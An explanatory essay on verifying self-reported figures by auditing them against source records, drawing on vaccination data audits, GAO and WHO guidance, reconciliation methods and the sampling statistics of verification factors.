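# Verifying self-reported data by auditing it against source records

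## What it takes to check a reported figure

A self-reported figure is a number or statement that an organisation gives about its own activity, such as how many children a government vaccinated, how many of a company's workers got hurt, or how many families a charity housed. Other people use these figures to set budgets, write laws or judge whether a programme works, and hardly any of them saw the events behind the figures. To check a figure, an auditor goes back to the source records, which are the first records anyone made of the events and which the organisation later used to produce the figure. For a vaccination total, these are the clinic's registers and tally sheets. For workplace injuries, they are the employer's injury log. The auditor measures how far the figure and the records disagree, then decides whether the figure is good enough for its intended use.

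Childhood vaccination makes a good first case, because researchers have followed its figures through nearly every step.

### From the injection to the published total

After vaccinating a child, a nurse makes one mark on a tally sheet and, in many clinics, also writes the child's name in a register. At the end of the month, someone at the clinic adds up the marks and reports the total to the district office. The district adds up its clinics' totals. The ministry then adds up the district totals, divides by an estimate of the number of children, and publishes the result as a coverage rate.

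Problems can start with the form used to record the data. *Recording vaccine doses administered* (Higgins-Steele, Shendale and colleagues, 2025) examined the tally sheets of 51 countries and territories. Of these, 84% had no instructions, and 53% gave the nurse a blank space that could be filled with strokes, numerals or anything else. On 18% there was no separate place for late doses, so a catch-up dose for an older child didn't properly fit anywhere. *Descriptive study of measles vaccination second dose reporting* covered 18 health facilities in Malawi, all of which had registers, but only one was using tally sheets.

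The next step is the monthly report. Mavimbe, Braa and Bjune (2005), in *Assessing immunization data quality from routine reports in Mozambique*, recounted the 2002 tally sheets of all seven facilities that gave vaccinations in Cuamba, a district of about 180,000 people. They set the recounts beside what the facilities had reported to the district, and what the district had reported onward:

| Vaccine | Tally sheets | Facility reports | District reports |
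|---|---|---|---|
| BCG (tuberculosis) | 5,483 | 5,879 | 5,903 |
| Diphtheria, tetanus, pertussis and hepatitis B, third dose | 3,457 | 3,674 | 3,656 |
| Measles | 3,095 | 3,332 | 3,428 |

Most of the inflation, 6 to 8%, occurred between the tally sheet and the facility report. The district office then changed the numbers by less than 3%, in one case lowering them.

The district total was off by 7%, but the error varied widely between facilities. One large facility gave almost two thirds of the BCG doses, and its report came within about 1% of its tally sheets. A small one, facility A, reported 288 BCG doses but had only 89 on its tally sheets. Its report matched the tally sheets exactly in the four months for which they existed, and all 199 extra doses came from the eight months with no sheet.

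When a clinic reported doses for a month with no tally sheets, staff may have given the doses and lost the sheets, or they may never have given them. Health workers told Mavimbe and colleagues that they had no files, hole punches or staples to keep their sheets together. The same workers said of district managers, "they want a good performance, so we provide them good data", and reported that managers threatened to withhold salaries when a facility missed its target. Mavimbe and colleagues attributed the doses reported without sheets mainly to this pressure. That is plausible, but a missing sheet doesn't show whether the doses were given. Other errors were plainly innocent, such as those that workers blamed on calculators with very small buttons. Nor did every error make a clinic's performance look better. Facility G tallied 86 BCG doses in August and reported none.

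Combining figures at the district office can make errors harder to trace. Cuamba's district form held only the sum for all facilities, so a higher official who doubted the total could not tell which clinic to ask about. Clerks then type the numbers into a national database. *Assessment of the Quality of post-abortion care records* reports that double counting and faulty addition at this stage inflated the number of antenatal visits in Uganda. *Concordance of rapid diagnostic test results*, which compared malaria tests in four African countries, found that Nigerian clinic registers recorded only about 74 positive tests for every 100 in the national system. In Benin and Côte d'Ivoire the two sources roughly agreed on average, but they differed considerably at individual facilities.

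Such figures are not generally worthless. *Assessing the quality of data for selected reproductive health indicators* reports that 92% of 13,612 values in Bangladesh matched the original records. But readers can't tell from a published total whether it is as accurate as the Bangladesh data or as inaccurate as facility A's.

### What GAO means by reliable data

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, defines reliable data in *Assessing Data Reliability* (2019), its guide for government auditors. GAO considers data reliable when they are accurate enough, complete enough and applicable to the purpose.

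Accuracy is "the extent that recorded data reflect the actual underlying information". If the clinic reports 288 doses but gave 89, the figure is inaccurate. Completeness is the extent to which "relevant data records and fields are present and sufficiently populated". Facility G's data are incomplete because its August doses are missing, and a register with half its birth dates blank is also incomplete. Data are applicable if, as collected, they are valid measures of what the auditor wants to know. Even an accurate and complete count of doses is not applicable to a question about how many children fell ill.

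The standard for checking data depends on how the data will be used. GAO asks auditors whether the data can support a specific conclusion, and they can answer yes, no, or that there isn't enough evidence to tell. It does not require them to certify the whole database or the data to be free of errors.

GAO also requires auditors to assess a figure even when they name its source. "According to the ministry, 95% of infants received the vaccine" can be an accurate report of what the ministry said even if the real share is 60%, and readers will still act on the 95%. The rule covers a number copied from a published table, as well as one that an official gave in conversation if it came from a data system.

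Auditors can usually report figures that only provide context without assessing them. An auditor writing about Americans without health insurance must assess the estimate of how many there are, but can take the total US population from the census as background without further work. Background figures must still be assessed when they carry risk of their own. GAO's example is an estimate of how many dietary supplements Americans take, when that estimate is the reason for auditing the regulator.

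### Three questions that people confuse

"Is this figure right?" contains at least three questions:

1. Does the report match the record?
2. Does the record match the event?
3. Does the figure measure what the user wants to know?

Data can become inaccurate or incomplete when a child's information is recorded in the register or when the register is used to compile the report. This is partly why people check the register against the child and the report against the register together. Whether the data are applicable depends on who is using them.

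Much data verification only compares the report with the record. In the World Health Organization's manual for checking clinic data, *Site assessment of data quality* (2020), the verification exercise aims to find out whether each reporting level summarised its source documents correctly and passed the result on. The manual lists arithmetic errors, copying errors and missing documents as the usual causes of a mismatch. Such a recount is worth doing, but it cannot detect a register entry for a child whom nobody vaccinated.

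Dara Malo, a district in southern Ethiopia, reported that 94.8% of infants had received their third dose of pentavalent vaccine, which protects against whooping cough among other diseases. Between August 2018 and January 2019, it had a whooping cough outbreak with 1,840 reported cases and six deaths. *Immunization data quality and decision making in pertussis outbreak management* (Argaw, Desta and colleagues, 2022) examined a year of records from the district office and its 27 health posts and health centres. Recounts from the registers came to 95.2% of the reported number for the first pentavalent dose, 104.2% for the third and 98.6% for measles, all within the 90 to 110% that Ethiopian guidance treats as consistent.

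The reports agreed with the registers, but the registers probably did not match the doses children had actually received. The tally sheets accounted for only 45 to 51% of the reported doses, and a survey covering 595 children also pointed to heavy over-reporting. An auditor who compared the reports only with the registers would have passed the figures.

The registers probably overstated vaccination coverage, but the evidence has gaps. Argaw and colleagues suspect that a shortage of tally sheets explains some of the difference between the tallies and the registers. The shortage would not explain why the household survey also disagreed with the registers, although the survey relied partly on parents' memories. Still, both sources differed from the registers in the same direction, and the district was in the middle of an outbreak. The response team first treated 471 people for suspected pneumonia,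 and the investigation turned to whooping cough only after about two months. Argaw and colleagues think the high reported coverage may have contributed to this delay by making whooping cough seem less likely.

A figure can also pass both comparisons and still mislead if someone uses it for something it doesn't measure. GAO gives an example from the US census, which may count how many natural-born children live with their parents. Even if the published count matches the census returns, and the returns match the households, it would be wrong to use that count as the total number of natural-born children in the country, because some of them live elsewhere.

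This error is common with vaccination data, because people usually want to know how well protected the local children are, but clinics count doses. One Cuamba facility reported BCG coverage of 335% for the first quarter of 2003. The health worker explained that he had been vaccinating people from the neighbouring district, and the meeting moved on. If he was right, he had recorded real doses correctly, but the coverage rate was still meaningless because his count included children who were not in the population figure he divided by. WHO also warns that two estimates of the population can give very different coverage rates from the same count of doses. Even a rate that covers the right children measures injections rather than immunity. A dose spoiled by heat looks the same on a tally sheet as a good one, and four of the outbreak investigations in *Attack Rate, Case Fatality Rate and Predictors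 of Pertussis Outbreak*, a review of whooping cough in Ethiopia, found local health posts without working refrigerators for their vaccines.

### What the auditor needs

An auditor needs a definition of the quantity before counting it. Higgins-Steele and colleagues found a box for "fully immunised" on 12 of their 51 tally sheets. Three of those sheets set the age limit at one year and another set it at two. Adding such counts together gives a total with no definite meaning, even if every nurse filled in her sheet carefully.

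The auditor also needs access to the records. *Factors that affect immunization data quality in Kabarole District, Uganda* describes a 2015 audit of 49 health centres, in which 32 centres had consistent figures, 13 over-reported and two under-reported. The auditors could not check the remaining two because the person with the key to the records was away. Legal obstacles are more common. GAO notes that auditors are particularly likely to lack access when the data come from private organisations, international agencies or other countries, where they may have no authority to ask for more.

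The check should also be independent of whoever reported the figure, which is harder to achieve than it looks. WHO recommends some independence in its surveys of clinics, but it also wants the health ministry, whose performance the figures describe, to manage the surveys closely. It advises survey teams to tell clinics the date of a visit several weeks ahead. Both recommendations make sense, because the ministry has to act on the results and the staff who know the files have to be there. But the notice also gives a clinic time to tidy or alter its records.

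An independent auditor can still depend on evidence supplied by the party being audited. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) checks employers' injury logs, and GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2009) examined how well it does so. According to Reliable Plant's summary of the findings, *Enhancing OSHA audit process could improve data accuracy*, OSHA each year audited about 250 of some 130,000 worksites in high-hazard industries and did not routinely interview workers, the only source of information independent of the employer. An inspector who reads only the employer's records can confirm that they agree with each other, but will not learn about an injury that a worker was afraid to report. The U.S. Department of Labor, OSHA's parent department, acknowledged that GAO had named intimidation of workers among the likely causes of inaccurate records.

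GAO follows the US government auditing standards in having auditors assume that management is "neither dishonest nor of unquestioned honesty". Auditors may accept documents as genuine unless they have reason to doubt them, but they also look for such reasons, including pay or performance targets that give staff a motive to enter a particular number. In Cuamba, an auditor who assumed honesty would have attributed facility A's 199 doses to lost paperwork, while one who assumed dishonesty would have attributed them to fraud. A neutral auditor has to look for other evidence, such as how much vaccine the clinic received in those months.

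Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, is hard to check because the developer is usually a private company that holds the machine logs and doesn't have to show them to outsiders. AI incidents are hard to check because people disagree about what counts as one, and because the auditor has no record to start from if nobody noticed an incident or wrote it down.

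## Matching reported figures to source records

An auditor can start from either the report or the records. Tracing to source means picking an entry in the report and looking for the record that supports it. GAO suggests this when auditors worry that a database includes ineligible cases or that staff entered data incorrectly. Tracing from source means picking a record and looking for it in the report. GAO suggests this when auditors worry that some records never reached the database.

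Suppose a clinic's register lists 100 tuberculosis patients, the district's database lists 95 patients for the same clinic, and 90 names appear in both. An auditor who looks up all 95 database entries in the register will find that five aren't there. She won't discover the ten patients missing from the database, because she is only looking up names that are already in it. If she starts from the register instead, she will find those ten patients but miss the five extra entries. Comparing the two totals would show a difference of only five, although the database contains 15 errors. If the database had ten extra names instead of five, the totals would match.

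Financial auditors use the same two checks under other names. In vouching, they pick sales from the ledger and look for the order, delivery note and payment, to test whether the sales happened (existence). In tracing, they pick delivery notes and look for each one in the ledger, to test whether the company left any sales out (completeness). How much of each they do depends on whether the company is more tempted to overstate or understate the figure. Companies are more often tempted to overstate sales, so auditors vouch them. With debts the temptation is to understate, so auditors check whether any bills paid shortly after the year's end belonged in that year's accounts.

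The same reasoning applies to clinics and factories. A clinic with a vaccination target has a motive to report extra doses, so it is more urgent to trace reported doses back to the source records. An employer has a motive to leave injuries out of the log, so the auditor should start from records such as the first-aid book or compensation claims and look for each injury in the log. If she only checked the log's entries against medical files, she could find every entry genuine even if half the injuries were missing.

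Both checks need a list of individual entries, but many reports consist of a single number. GAO advises auditors who receive a summary figure to ask for the file of individual records behind it. A clinic that reports on a monthly paper form may have no such file, in which case the auditor has to recount the source records.

### The Data Quality Audit

Recounting is the core of the Data Quality Audit, a method for checking the figures of HIV, tuberculosis and malaria programmes. According to MEASURE Evaluation's *Data Quality*, the audit was made for the US government's AIDS programme and the Global Fund, which pays for work on all three diseases. Several organisations developed it together so that programmes and national partners could share one method, according to MEASURE Evaluation (2019), a project funded by the US Agency for International Development. They found through using it that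 programmes also needed a version for checking themselves. WHO later produced a broader toolkit with the Global Fund, MEASURE Evaluation and the vaccine funder Gavi, and WHO's *Data quality review* (2017) gives detailed instructions for most of the steps below.

Auditors first choose indicators, which are defined quantities such as the number of confirmed malaria cases in a month. WHO recommends checking up to five, one for each health programme, over three months. FHI 360's *Data Verification and Improvement Guide* (2021), which a development organisation wrote for its own projects, gives priority to the indicators that donors require, then adds others, including new ones and any that staff don't clearly understand.

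Auditors also have to choose which sites to visit. WHO's teams draw a representative sample from a master list of facilities, so a clinic missing from the list cannot be selected. FHI 360 lets projects with many sites limit routine checks to those that contribute 80% of the results. This covers most of the total with fewer visits, but it can miss the worst reporting. In Cuamba, most of the BCG doses reported by facility A had no tally sheets behind them, but the facility accounted for only about 5% of the district's reported total, so an auditor who went to the biggest sites might well have skipped it.

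The auditor next assesses the reporting system, which takes up to an hour at a clinic and consists mostly of questions to whoever compiles the data. WHO's teams ask whether the clinic has trained staff and written guidelines, whether it ran out of registers or forms in the past six months, and whether supervisors give written feedback on data quality. The answers help explain errors found in the recount. They also give the auditor some idea of how reliable the data are for months she won't recount, since a clinic that ran out of forms in July probably kept worse records that month. The assessment can't replace the recount, because a clinic with trained staff and enough forms can still report the wrong number.

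The team then checks that the source documents exist for every month in the period and are filled in properly. For tuberculosis, WHO looks for six items in the register: the year of registration, sex, age, type of disease, whether the patient had been treated before, and the laboratory result. The benchmark is for at least 95% of reported cases to have all six. A missing laboratory result matters more to the audit than a missing age, because without the result the auditor can't tell whether the patient belongs in a count of laboratory-confirmed cases.

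Before counting, FHI 360's teams ask clinic staff how they compiled the monthly figure and which documents they used. Clinics often record the same event in several places, and an auditor who counts from the wrong document will create a discrepancy. The team then counts every event in the period that meets the definition and compares the result with the clinic's report. WHO expects the two numbers to match exactly. Where they don't, its teams divide the recount by the reported number to get the verification factor.

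WHO calculates this factor only for clinics that have all their source documents and monthly reports, to separate inaccurate reporting from bad filing. That is sensible, but it means the 199 unsupported doses at facility A would not have counted as over-reporting. An audit of only the four months with tally sheets would have given the facility a perfect score, and an audit that included any other month would have excluded the facility from the calculation. WHO also has teams publish the share of clinics' documents that they could find, and the verification factor is hard to interpret without that figure.

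At the district office, the team adds up the monthly forms from all the district's clinics, including those outside the sample, and compares the sum with the total the district reported. The two can differ even if the clerk added correctly. The team's sum will be higher if a clinic's form arrived after the district had reported, and lower if the district has since lost a form.

The team repeats the exercise at each level where staff combine the figures, up to the ministry. In countries where districts type every clinic's numbers into an electronic system, WHO's teams recount only at the clinic and the district. They keep the district's result separate from the clinics' results, which lets them tell where an error entered, as in Cuamba.

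### Reconciling 120 cases with 104

After a recount, the auditor knows how big the discrepancy is but not what caused it. To find out, she reconciles the reported figure with the recount by listing the differences between them and explaining each one.

Suppose a clinic reported 120 confirmed malaria cases for March, but an auditor counts only 104 in its registers. The report is 16 cases too high, and the verification factor is 104/120, or 0.87. The auditor and the clerk who compiled the report then go through the registers and the clerk's worksheets to try to explain the difference.

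| Step | Cases | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's count | 104 | Positive tests dated in March |
| Late entries from February | +5 | Five rows dated February, written in among the March rows |
| Different case definition | +3 | Three patients treated without a positive test |
| Double counting | +2 | Two patients who appear in two registers |
| Arithmetic slips (net) | +2 | Two mistakes on the clerk's worksheet |
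| Unexplained | +4 | None |
| Clinic's report | 120 | |

The five late entries are patients who took their tests at the end of February. The nurse wrote them into the register only after the February report had gone, so the clerk included them in March. The auditor counted by test date, so she put them in February. She should recount February before accepting this explanation. If it is true, the February report will be five cases short. If that report already included these patients, the clinic has reported them twice.

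The three patients without a positive test had fevers that the nurse treated as malaria based on symptoms. WHO's indicator covers only cases that staff confirmed with a microscope or a rapid test. But WHO lets countries use all malaria cases if they don't collect the confirmed number, so a clerk who had learned the broader rule could have included these three in good faith.

The clerk counted two patients twice by adding the outpatient and ward registers together. Both patients had tested positive as outpatients and then moved to the ward, where another nurse entered them again.

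The table shows a net arithmetic error of two cases, but the clerk miscounted eight. On one page he misread a subtotal of 13 as 18, which added five cases, and he skipped another page that listed three.

That leaves four reported cases for which nobody can find a record or a reason.

### Why the remainder matters more than the total

Once the auditor knows the cause of an error, people who use the figure can usually correct it or adjust for it. The late entries don't matter to anyone who adds February and March together. Someone who wants to know how many people the clinic treated for malaria can add back the three patients without a test and use 107. The double counting and arithmetic errors just need correcting.

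The four unexplained cases are different because the auditor doesn't know the right number. A page may have fallen out of the register, in which case the clinic really had 108 confirmed cases, or the clerk may have rounded 116 up to 120 because it looked better. There could also be larger errors that partly cancel out. If the clerk invented ten cases and forgot six others, the difference would still be four. Without knowing the cause, the auditor also can't tell whether it affected the months she didn't check.

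A second clinic might also report 120 cases and have 104 in its registers, but with nobody able to explain any of the difference. Its verification factor would be the same 0.87, but its data could be wrong by any amount in any month, whereas the first clinic's data can mostly be corrected. A clinic with an unexplained gap of six cases is in some ways a worse source than one with a gap of 12 and a documented cause for every case.

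An error can still mislead people after the auditor has found its cause. If the clerk goes on including patients without a test, the clinic will report too many confirmed cases every month, and anyone comparing it with a stricter clinic will draw the wrong conclusion. The auditor also has to test the explanations she hears, because staff can nearly always think of a reason for a discrepancy. If she accepts "some of them were probably late", she can get the unexplained remainder down to zero without learning anything. A discrepancy should stay in the remainder unless a dated row or worksheet supports the explanation for it.

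WHO's survey teams record the reasons for discrepancies, but their tables give the percentage of clinics with each problem rather than the number of cases it accounts for. A clinic that misadded by one is counted the same as a clinic that misadded by 200. WHO also separates documents that were missing when the clerk wrote the report from those lost before the survey team arrived. This is useful because documents missing at the time of the report make the reported number too low, whereas documents lost later make the recount too low.

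### Checking one record against another

The auditor also cross-checks the source record by comparing it with a second record at the same site. At the invented clinic, this might help with the four unexplained cases.

She could start with the drug stock. Suppose the clinic began March with 90 courses of malaria treatment, received 100 and ended with 83, so it used 107. That is what she would expect from 104 confirmed patients and three whom the nurse treated on symptoms alone. (The five late entries got their drugs in February.) If the four unexplained cases were real patients, the clinic should have used about 111 courses. The stock is only weak evidence that they weren't real, because one miscounted box or a few patients who went home without drugs could explain the difference. WHO expects pharmacy records and reported figures to fall within a similar range, but not to match. Stock records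 are much better at exposing large inventions, such as a report of 200 treated patients when the clinic used only 107 courses.

For a finer check, the auditor can draw 20 patient cards and look for each patient in the register, then draw 20 patients from the register and look for their cards. A card with no matching row means the register is incomplete and her recount was too low. A row with no card could mean that the patient was invented or that the card was lost. Finding four cards for March patients who tested positive but weren't in the register would be good evidence of what happened to the missing cases.

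The value of a cross-check depends on who made the second record and when. If the nurse fills in the cards at the end of the month by copying the register, agreement only shows that she copied carefully. A laboratory log that a technician writes up during the day is better evidence. When two records disagree, as the registers and tally sheets did in Dara Malo, the auditor can't tell from the disagreement alone which one is right.

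FHI 360 also has teams visit or telephone some of the people on the list to ask whether they received the service. This can expose a fictitious patient even if the clinic forged a matching card and register entry. FHI 360 limits the questions to services from the past month, because people forget. It also tells teams to settle the ethical issues beforehand. These are serious for HIV programmes, because a stranger asking about treatment could reveal a patient's diagnosis to the family.

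### Why records are hard to match

Tracing is simplest when the report and the records share an identifier, such as a patient number. Often they don't, and the auditor has to match people by name, age and village. If one clerk writes "Mohammed" and another writes "Muhamad", she may conclude that the district left out a patient it did report. If two women in one village have the same name and age, she may match the wrong one and miss a real omission. Stricter matching rules produce more false omissions and looser ones hide more real ones, so she should list doubtful matches separately instead of counting them as matched or omitted.

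Different cut-off dates cause discrepancies even when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose a clinic ends its reporting month on the 25th, while the auditor counts by calendar month. The clinic's March report will include the last three days of February and leave out the last six days of March. If the clinic saw two cases a day in late February and five a day in late March, its report will be 24 cases lower than the auditor's count. The auditor can avoid this by recounting with the clinic's dates. Auditing a longer period also helps, because only the days at either end are affected.

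Definitions change too. If a ministry stops counting untested fevers as malaria in July, an auditor who applies the new rule to the whole year will wrongly find over-reporting in the first half. She needs the definition in force in each month. She may also need to count some months under both rules to tell a real fall in cases from a change in what the ministry counts. Clinics can also interpret the same rule differently, which GAO warns can make the combined data unreliable.

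The records may also have changed since the clinic sent its report. Say a clinic correctly reports 120 cases on 3 April, and a week later a hospital laboratory overturns two of the positive tests. The nurse crosses out the two rows, and an auditor who arrives in June counts 118. If the nurse dated her corrections, the auditor can work out what the register looked like on 3 April. In an electronic system, the new value may replace the old one, and FHI 360 notes that many programmes now have little or no paper trail. The auditor then needs a log of changes or a backup copy from around the reporting date. She should also ask whether the clinic told the district about the correction. If not, the district's total will still include the two cases.

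## Measuring the discrepancy from a sample

Auditors rarely have the time or money to recount the records at every clinic in a country, so they recount them at a sample of clinics and use the results to estimate how far the national figure is from the records. They need a way to express the discrepancy at each clinic, a way to combine the discrepancies across clinics, and some idea of how much the estimate would change if they had visited different clinics.

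### Reading the verification factor

The verification factor is the recount divided by the reported number, so it is below 1 when a clinic has over-reported. If the clinic reported 100 doses and the auditor counts 80, the factor is 0.80. If she counts 120, the factor is 1.20 and the clinic has under-reported. People often mistake a high factor for over-reporting.

The scale is also lopsided. A clinic that reports twice what it recorded gets a factor of 0.5, while one that reports half gets 2.0, which looks twice as far from a perfect score of 1. If a clinic reports 100 doses and its records show 80, the factor is 0.80. The auditor couldn't verify 20% of the reported doses, but the report is 25% higher than the records. A clinic that reports nothing has no factor, because the auditor would have to divide by zero. This would have happened with Cuamba's facility G in August.

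The acceptable deviation of the factor from 1 is a matter of convention. MEASURE Evaluation's *Routine Data Quality Assessment Tool User Manual* (2017) accepts anything from 0.90 to 1.10. According to MEASURE Evaluation's *Comparative Analysis of Data Quality Assessment Tools* (2018), a check used by the US government's AIDS programme fails any site that is off by more than 5%, so a clinic with a factor of 0.92 would fail that check despite being within the manual's range.

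MEASURE Evaluation also warns that the plus or minus sign on a result shows only the direction of the error. If a clinic over-reports by 15% one year and under-reports by 5% the next, its data have improved. To see the improvement, the auditor has to compare the sizes of the errors and ignore the signs.

### When errors cancel

Suppose an auditor recounts three clinics:

| Clinic | Reported | Recount | Verification factor | Absolute error |
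|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 20 |
| East | 200 | 220 | 1.10 | 20 |
| South | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| All three | 350 | 350 | 1.00 | 40 |

The overall factor is a perfect 1.00, even though two of the three clinics reported wrong numbers, because North's 20 extra doses cancelled out East's 20 missing ones.

To expose this, the auditor ignores the sign of each clinic's error before adding them up:

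total absolute error ÷ total reported = (20 + 20 + 0) ÷ 350 = 11%

MEASURE Evaluation's spreadsheet tool calculates the same result differently. It averages the distance of each clinic's factor from 1, giving more weight to clinics that reported more. Here the distances are 0.20, 0.10 and 0, and the weighted average is again 11%. The tool also gives an unweighted average, which would be 10% here. The unweighted average can mislead when clinics differ a lot in size, because a clinic that reported two doses and gave one would count as much as a hospital that reported 5,000.

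Whether cancellation matters depends on how the figure is used. Someone ordering next year's vaccine for all three clinics needs only the total, which is correct because the errors happened to cancel, though they may not next year. The reports would mislead someone deciding which clinic needs more nurses, because they make North look busier than it is and East quieter.

Errors can also cancel within a clinic. If its report is 30 too high in April and 30 too low in May, the two-month factor is 1.00. The auditor can catch this by calculating the absolute error for each month, but this also counts a batch of late entries as two errors, even though the two-month total is correct. It makes sense to calculate the error over the same period that people use when they rely on the data.

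### From a few clinics to a national figure

If a ministry reports a million doses and the auditor's sample gives a factor of 0.80, her best estimate is that the country's records support about 800,000. This estimate works only if she picked the clinics at random, with a known chance of picking each one. If the ministry chose the clinics, or she went to those near the main road, the factor describes only the places she visited.

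A purely random sample would scatter the clinics across the country, and the team would spend most of its time driving. Auditors therefore usually pick a few districts at random and then pick clinics within each. An audit of this kind that WHO designed for Gavi called for four districts and six clinics in each, as many as two teams could visit in two weeks.

Each district's factor is the product of two ratios. If six clinics reported 1,000 doses to the district office and the auditors count 900 in the clinics' records, the first ratio is 0.90. If the district office's files show that it reported 10,000 doses to the ministry from all its clinics, but the ministry's files show 10,500 for that district, the second ratio is 10,000/10,500, or 0.95. The district factor is then 0.86. The national factor is a weighted average of the four district factors.

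Picking clinics in groups saves travel but makes the estimate less certain. Clinics in the same district send their forms to the same clerk, answer to the same supervisor and tend to run out of tally sheets in the same month, so the auditor often learns little from the sixth clinic that she hadn't learned from the first five. Statisticians measure this with the design effect, which is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of clinics picked per district and ρ measures how alike clinics in the same district are, from 0 if they are no more alike than any two clinics in the country to 1 if they are identical. With six clinics per district and a ρ of 0.4, the design effect is 3, so the 24 clinics provide as much information as eight picked independently.

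With only four districts, the range of plausible answers can be very wide. Suppose the district factors are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.70, with equal weights. Their average is 0.85. The usual 95% confidence interval for four districts is the average plus or minus 3.18 standard errors, which here runs from about 0.68 to 1.02. The auditor can't rule out that the country's records support all the doses it claimed, or only about two thirds of them.

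Differences in clinic size widen the range further. If an auditor samples seven clinics, and one gave 65% of the doses (much as in Cuamba) while the other six gave equal shares of the rest, the weighted average depends mostly on the largest clinic. The average is then about as uncertain as one taken over two or three clinics of equal size.

The Gavi audits gave each district a chance of selection in proportion to the doses it reported, so auditors were four times as likely to visit a district that reported 40,000 doses as one that reported 10,000. This puts the effort where most of the doses are. It also makes auditors somewhat more likely to visit a district that inflated its numbers and less likely to visit one that forgot to report.

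More sites would also help, but an estimate accurate to within 10% can require up to 55 sites in 30 districts, according to MEASURE Evaluation. The Global Fund carried out 96 audits of this type between 2008 and 2010 and usually covered nine to 12 clinics in each, and even that took four consultants about two weeks. A sample of ten clinics is often enough to find out what is going wrong, such as missing registers or clerks who misunderstand a definition, but not to estimate the discrepancy reliably for a whole country.

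### What the vaccination audits found

Two companies hired by Gavi audited 27 countries in 2002 and 2003. Gavi rewarded countries according to how many infants they gave three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, so governments had a financial motive to overstate the number. The auditors could not calculate a national factor for Nigeria or Sudan because the district or national data were inadequate. The factors for the other 25 countries ranged from 0.40 to 1.06.

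| National factor | Countries | Share of audited districts between 0.85 and 1.15 | Lowest and highest district factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 or higher | 9 | 72% | 0.48 and 1.31 |
| 0.70 to 0.84 | 7 | 43% | 0.31 and 1.43 |
| Below 0.70 | 9 | 11% | 0.04 and 1.06 |

Even in the nine best countries, more than a quarter of the districts were off by over 15%. The national factors looked better partly because over-reporting in some districts offset under-reporting in others.

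The auditors visited 557 clinics and found that 53% had reported figures within about 15% of their records, 40% had over-reported and 7% had under-reported. As in Cuamba, most of the discrepancy arose between the clinic and the district office, a step that accounted for an average of 89% of the doses auditors couldn't verify.

Of the 223 clinics classed as "over-reported", 120 had records that disagreed with their reports, 80 were mainly missing records, and the rest had both problems. The auditors treated a dose without a record as unverified, so a clinic that gave every dose it reported but threw away its tally sheets would get a low factor. Under these rules, Cuamba's facility A would have been one of the worst over-reporters, whereas under WHO's later method it would have received no score.

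The national factors were also imprecise, with confidence intervals that averaged about 30% either way. A country with a measured factor of 0.77 might have had a true factor near 0.5 or close to 1, so its place in the middle row of the table is unreliable. The overall pattern is harder to explain by chance. Sampling error should make some countries' factors too high and others too low, but 16 of the 25 were below 0.85 and none were above 1.06. Over-reporting or lost paperwork must have been common, and probably both were.

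The auditors also scored each office's record-keeping, using questions on topics such as supervision and the storage of forms. Clinics averaged 69% in the countries with the best factors and 49% in those with the worst. Ministries' scores were unrelated to the accuracy of the data, averaging 63% in the best group and 66% in the worst, so an auditor who checked only a ministry's procedures would have learned almost nothing about the accuracy of the national figure.

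To check for mistakes that a recount can't find, auditors in one test asked health workers to fill in vaccination cards for 20 imaginary children. Only 59% filled in every card correctly.

Much of the published analysis of these audits comes from people involved in running them. Bosch-Capblanch, Bchir and Ronveaux, in *The accuracy of the immunisation information systems*, disclose that one of them worked for Gavi and another for WHO, and that the rest of their team had worked for the groups that carried out the audits. This is a reason to be cautious about claims that the audits improved matters. It matters less for the factors themselves, because they embarrassed the countries that Gavi and WHO were supporting.

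### The chance of finding a bad record

Sometimes the auditor is less interested in the average error than in whether a database contains any false entries at all. Suppose a share p of the entries is false. If she picks one entry at random, the chance that it is genuine is 1 − p. If she picks n entries, the chance that they are all genuine is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)ⁿ. Her chance of finding at least one false entry is therefore:

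1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of entries are false, an auditor needs to check 59 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, because the chance of finding none is 0.95^59, or just under 0.05. If 1% are false, the auditor needs to check 299. The number needed is approximately 3 divided by the share of false entries.

| Share of entries that are false | Entries needed for a 95% chance of finding one | Chance of finding one in a sample of 300 |
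|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 299 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 26% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 3% |

Random sampling is good at detecting common problems but usually misses rare ones unless the sample is very large. If one entry in 10,000 is false, an auditor who checks 300 at random has a 97% chance of finding no false entries. In a database of 10,000 entries with one false entry, she would have to check 9,500 to have a 95% chance of finding it. The same limit would apply to an inspector who re-ran random pieces of an AI developer's computing work.

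The formula also works in reverse. If the auditor checks 299 entries and finds nothing wrong, she can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% are false. In a database of 100,000 entries, nearly 1,000 could still be false.

Auditors often use smaller samples, comparing 20 patient cards with the register, as in the malaria example earlier. If 5% of the cards have no matching row, a sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one of them. If 1% have no matching row, the chance is 18%.

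Real audits also do worse than the formula suggests, partly because false entries come in clumps. If one clinic in 100 invents all of its patients and the other 99 are honest, about 1% of entries are false. An auditor who checks 30 entries at each of ten random clinics, 300 in all, has a 95% chance of catching the fraud according to the formula. Her real chance is 10%, because she can find false entries only if the dishonest clinic is among her ten. Checking more entries at each clinic wouldn't improve her chance.

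The other reason is that auditors miss false entries. If an auditor recognises only half of the false entries she checks, a sample of 59 gives her a 78% chance of finding at least one, instead of 95%. MEASURE Evaluation found that its teams tend to overlook errors they see at many sites, perhaps because a mistake that everyone makes starts to look like normal procedure.

### Choosing records by size or risk

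The usual response to these limits is to give some records a higher chance of selection than others. Financial auditors often give each recorded dollar an equal chance, so they are 100 times as likely to pick a $10,000 invoice as a $100 one. This works well for finding large overstatements but badly for finding understatements, because an invoice recorded at a tenth of its true value is only a tenth as likely to be picked as it would be if recorded correctly.

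Health programmes do something similar with clinics. According to MEASURE Evaluation, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends that the groups it funds annually check the sites that treat 80% of their HIV patients.

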